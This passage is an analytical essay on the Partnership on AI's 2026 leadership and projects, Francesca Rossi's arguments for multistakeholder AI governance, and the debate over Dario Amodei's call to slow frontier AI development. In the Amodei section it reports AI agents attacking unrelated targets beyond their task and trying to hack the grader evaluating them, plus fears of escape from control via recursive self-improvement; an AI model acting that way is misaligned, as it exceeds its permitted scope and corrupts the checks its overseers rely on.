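Holland's term as chair ended in 2026, and he became chair emeritus. On 25 March, the Partnership on AI announced that Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC and a vice-chair under Holland, would succeed him. According to the Partnership on AI, the new vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan, chief scientist at Capital One, and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab.

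None of the three new leaders works for a founding company, whereas Holland and Eric Horvitz, who chaired the board in its early years, both did. Outsiders therefore have more visible authority than they had in 2017. But the founders keep their right to appoint directors, and a chair cannot overrule the rest of the board.

PAI had more than 150 partners in over 20 countries by mid-2026. It met many of them in Geneva that July, and in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) it acknowledged that AI governance meetings, including its own, were often too expensive and hard to reach for civil society and participants from poorer countries. Such costs are one practical reason a partner can have little influence, which was Access Now's complaint in 2020.

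PAI scheduled an anniversary celebration in New York for 26 October 2026. The top sponsor of its *Evening of Impact* was to receive a "presented by" credit, a leading speaking slot and 20 seats. PAI also drew up a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031, centred on trust throughout the chain of organisations that build and use AI, with a focus on human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. On 8 October it followed the plan with a new area of work on AI and psychological well-being and eight new partners in that field.

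The most ambitious anniversary projects are meant to supply the proof that Finlay found missing. Organisations will use the Global AI Progress Hub to record their actions, progress and results on responsible AI. PAI will then publish an annual report assessing whether those actions have had real effects, and a working group of partners and outsiders will guide the method. Because the organisations describe their own conduct, the hub has the same weakness as the synthetic media case studies unless PAI checks the entries against other evidence. Partners are also helping to pay for the work, and some may be among the organisations it assesses. PAI plans to open the hub to the public in spring 2027.

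## Rossi's public case for multistakeholder governance, 2017 to 2026

Rossi left the board before PAI planned its progress hub, but she has continued to argue in public for the kind of work PAI does. Her earliest statements were about the need for different kinds of expertise. She praised the mix of disciplines at FLI's January 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California. In 2019 she told Fortune that AI experts alone could neither identify nor resolve the problems their technology raises. If engineers overlook some problems, a company has to involve outsiders before it decides what to work on, rather than bring in a lawyer or a sociologist only to help with solutions.

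Her interviews from 2020 to 2022 ranged more widely, covering coordination between countries, regulation and the need for companies to listen to outsiders. By then she spoke for IBM as well as for herself. In her written testimony to the Italian Chamber of Deputies, *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all’Intelligenza Artificiale* (Rossi, 2023), she introduced herself as both a researcher and IBM's global leader for AI ethics.

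### What outsiders know, and why trust pays

She returned to these themes in an interview with the Italian magazine Formiche, published on 7 October 2026. Covato (2026), in *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*, asked her which existing risks governments, companies and citizens underestimate. Rossi gave four:

- Systems that learn from data can reproduce and amplify inequality in employment, credit and healthcare, often in ways that are hard to detect.
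- People are losing confidence in their ability to establish what is true, which she considered a wider problem than disinformation itself.
- Relying on machines too much or too uncritically can weaken people's capacity to judge, learn and decide. She thought this was perhaps the most underestimated risk.
- Public debate concentrates on how many jobs AI will transform and much less on how to train people and redesign their roles.

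These examples support her claim about expertise. A bank's engineers can measure how often a model rejects applicants, but a rejected applicant may know that the record behind the decision is wrong. Workers often know better than the developers automating their jobs which parts need human judgement. However, the examples only show that companies should consult such people. Consultation does not give them power over the result, and Access Now left PAI partly because it thought civil society had too little power there.

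Rossi says a company would listen because trust is good for business. She told Covato that safety and competitiveness do not conflict. She thinks the main competitive advantage in the coming years will come from building reliable systems that deserve trust rather than from having the most powerful models.

This is plausible when the customer suffers the harm. A hospital that buys an unreliable diagnostic system will probably look for another supplier. But when a credit model rejects a loan applicant, the model builder's customer is the bank, which could be satisfied with a system that treats some applicants unfairly. The applicant may never learn that a model was involved. Companies have a reason to keep their buyers' trust, but protecting everyone else usually takes law or public pressure.

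The argument also suits IBM, which sells AI to other businesses and is not among the companies competing to build the most powerful models. Some of Rossi's language is close to the company's. In July 2026, Giuseppe Beretta, chief technology officer of IBM Consulting Italia, said that the challenge for businesses was to expand innovation safely, with governance built in from the start, rather than to slow it. Rossi said much the same about AI development as a whole that November.

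Other parts of her case seem to be more her own. Her interest in learning from other disciplines goes back to her year at Radcliffe, before she joined IBM. IBM's interests also don't easily explain her worry that people will let machines think for them, since a company that sells AI gains little from warning customers against depending on it.

Rossi does not treat voluntary work as a replacement for law. She served on the European Commission's expert group and testified to Italian legislators, and according to Covato, she still works with governments and international bodies on rules and standards. But the international cooperation she described in October was mostly technical.

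### Standards across political divides

Covato asked whether competition between the United States and China would make shared international rules harder to develop. Rossi said dialogue was complex but not impossible, because the two countries had concrete interests in common. No country wants AI systems that escape control, carry out large-scale cyberattacks or destabilise the information people rely on. She thought agreement was possible on international standards, evaluation and testing methods, and sharing safety practices, and mentioned the work of the OECD and the United Nations.

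Rossi said that technical standards have often overcome political divisions because they meet practical needs that both sides share. She called the contribution of companies, scientists and civil society "essential" for keeping channels open when governments find it harder to talk.

This is a stronger case for multistakeholder bodies than the one IBM published under her name in 2016, which was mainly about giving users a voice. Researchers from rival countries can compare testing methods without waiting for their governments to settle a trade dispute. If relations improve, the governments can build on that work.

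The comparison with other technical standards has limits. A manufacturer that ignores a common plug or file format loses customers, so most companies follow the standard voluntarily. But a company that skips a safety test may save time and overtake its rivals. Two countries can therefore agree on how to test a model even if neither is willing to hold back a model that fails.

Agreement on testing would still be useful, because governments could not check a stricter agreement without it. Companies and campaigners can keep the conversation going and improve its technical content, but only governments can commit to limiting what their countries build.

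### Amodei's appeal to slow down

Covato's interview took place a few weeks into an argument over whether AI companies should slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had started it on 12 September 2026 with an essay calling on them to do so (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). Amodei had sat with Rossi on PAI's first board.

Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. The second was his fear that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

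His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

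He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its competitors.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.
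3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if they used it well. It would also allow time for public deliberation. Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, a position close to Rossi's.

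The appeal won support from his competitors. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing development. President Trump objected that slowing down would help China.

China is also the main constraint on Amodei's plan. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) notes Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. If that lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, he needs China to slow down as well. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also points out that Amodei warns advanced AI could escape human control, yet assumes it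 would keep obeying the Chinese state.

Amodei himself also calls the forecast of 6 to 12 months a worry, and he did not derive it from a measured trend. The case for more caution does not depend on that date, since the agents in the incident had already attacked targets outside their task. But how urgently and how much companies need to slow down depends heavily on how soon such a swarm could do serious damage.

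### Whether a slowdown is possible

The programme of a conference in Cannes listed Rossi, as IBM's AI ethics leader, among the speakers in a February 2024 debate on whether to slow down AI research. On 26 November 2026, at an event held by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, she said that "stopping or slowing a global process is impossible", according to the agency's report by Pulcini (2026), *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile, ma si può integrare la governance*. A longer extract in Zazoom's *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell’Ai è impossibile ma si può integrare la governance* (2026) includes her reason, which is that some may agree to slow down and others may not.

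Amodei (2026) agrees with Rossi about stopping AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree about slowing it down, and Rossi's reason supports less than she claimed. A slowdown does not need everyone's consent, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Those who refuse to take part matter if they are close enough to catch up.

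There are signs that leading companies can hold back. Gibson reported that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards. That was one product, and a company can delay a release while continuing its research at full speed. Still, OpenAI delayed the launch despite strong commercial pressure not to.

AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* argues that regulation in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If this is right, Amodei's limit is too strict, since each month of delay would shrink the American lead by less than a month. US regulation would do little to slow a Chinese laboratory that relied mostly on its own research.

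In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommended that Washington use its dialogue with China to develop guidelines and prepare ways of verifying compliance. These proposals make sense only if a slowdown is possible, but they are not evidence that the two governments would agree to one.

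The case for Rossi's view is strongest when only one company pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a news report in which Anthropic itself said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the missing wider deliberation. A lone pause would therefore achieve little, and a worldwide halt is not achievable. The remaining disagreement is about whether a handful of companies and two governments could slow down together.

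Rossi's comments to Formiche seven weeks earlier give some reason to think they could. If no country wants AI that escapes control, both the United States and China have a motive to avoid building it too quickly. She could reply that a country gives up very little by agreeing on a test but may lose a lead by slowing down. That is a good reason to expect standards to come first, but a slowdown would still be possible, though difficult. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed one of the easier steps, the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

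### Developing governance and capabilities together

At the Adnkronos event, Rossi also objected that slowing the development of new capabilities means treating it as separate from the development of governance. She proposed integrating the two.

This criticism is a poor description of Amodei's proposal, which would slow development so that risk prevention can catch up and would require outside evaluators to confirm that it has. Governance would set the pace of development, which is one way of integrating the two. The criticism would be fair if the pause lasted for a fixed period, because companies could wait six months, learn nothing and resume with the same safeguards as before.

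Rossi's view that governance and capabilities have to advance together may also require slowing capabilities somewhat. If governance falls behind, either it has to speed up or work on capabilities has to wait. Better tools and more staff can speed up some governance work, such as documentation and testing, but a company cannot easily shorten the time needed for legislation or for consulting the people affected. Rossi has long argued for this kind of consultation, so she has more reason than most to want the time for it.

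IBM's own research suggests governance is already falling behind. Two thirds of the 2,000 senior technology executives it surveyed worldwide said others held them responsible for AI systems they did not fully control, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *due terzi dei Cio e Cto responsabile per sistemi che non controlla*. Seventy per cent said teams in their companies were deploying technology faster than the IT department could monitor it. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor also reported that 86% of the Italian executives faced medium or high pressure from their leadership to speed up the use of AI agents, but only 9% felt fully ready to manage them on a large scale.

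The survey covered businesses that use AI, not the laboratories that build it, and IBM sells help with the problem the survey found. But these businesses are the customers whose demand for trustworthy AI is supposed to reward careful companies. Many of them are under pressure to adopt AI before they can supervise it, which weakens the argument that the market will produce governance as well as capabilities.

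Rossi and Amodei also have different dangers in mind. Slowing the most advanced models would do little about a hiring system that already discriminates, and the people it affects can help expose the fault. Civil society groups cannot identify a problem with a swarm of agents inside a laboratory, even if the company listens to them, because they cannot see the training process or the tests. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have that access. Rossi's argument also requires it, since outsiders can find what engineers miss only if companies let them look.

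Access alone may not give outside evaluators much independence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that they would either earn salaries that depended on Anthropic's investors or earn far less than the engineers beside them and eventually apply for jobs at the company. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replied that banks have supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf thought Amodei's concern was sincere but that his proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026) likewise judged that a voluntary slowdown without laws would be difficult.

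This criticism resembles the charge of ethics washing against PAI, and applies to Rossi's approach as much as to Amodei's. Standards, shared practices and consultation all depend on companies' consent unless a government makes them compulsory. In November, Amodei partly addressed the criticism. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and outlined legislation that would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pacing of AI development.

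Even with a law of this kind, the work might not succeed in the time available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Rossi's case depends on a similar assumption, that people can develop adequate governance as fast as companies develop new capabilities.
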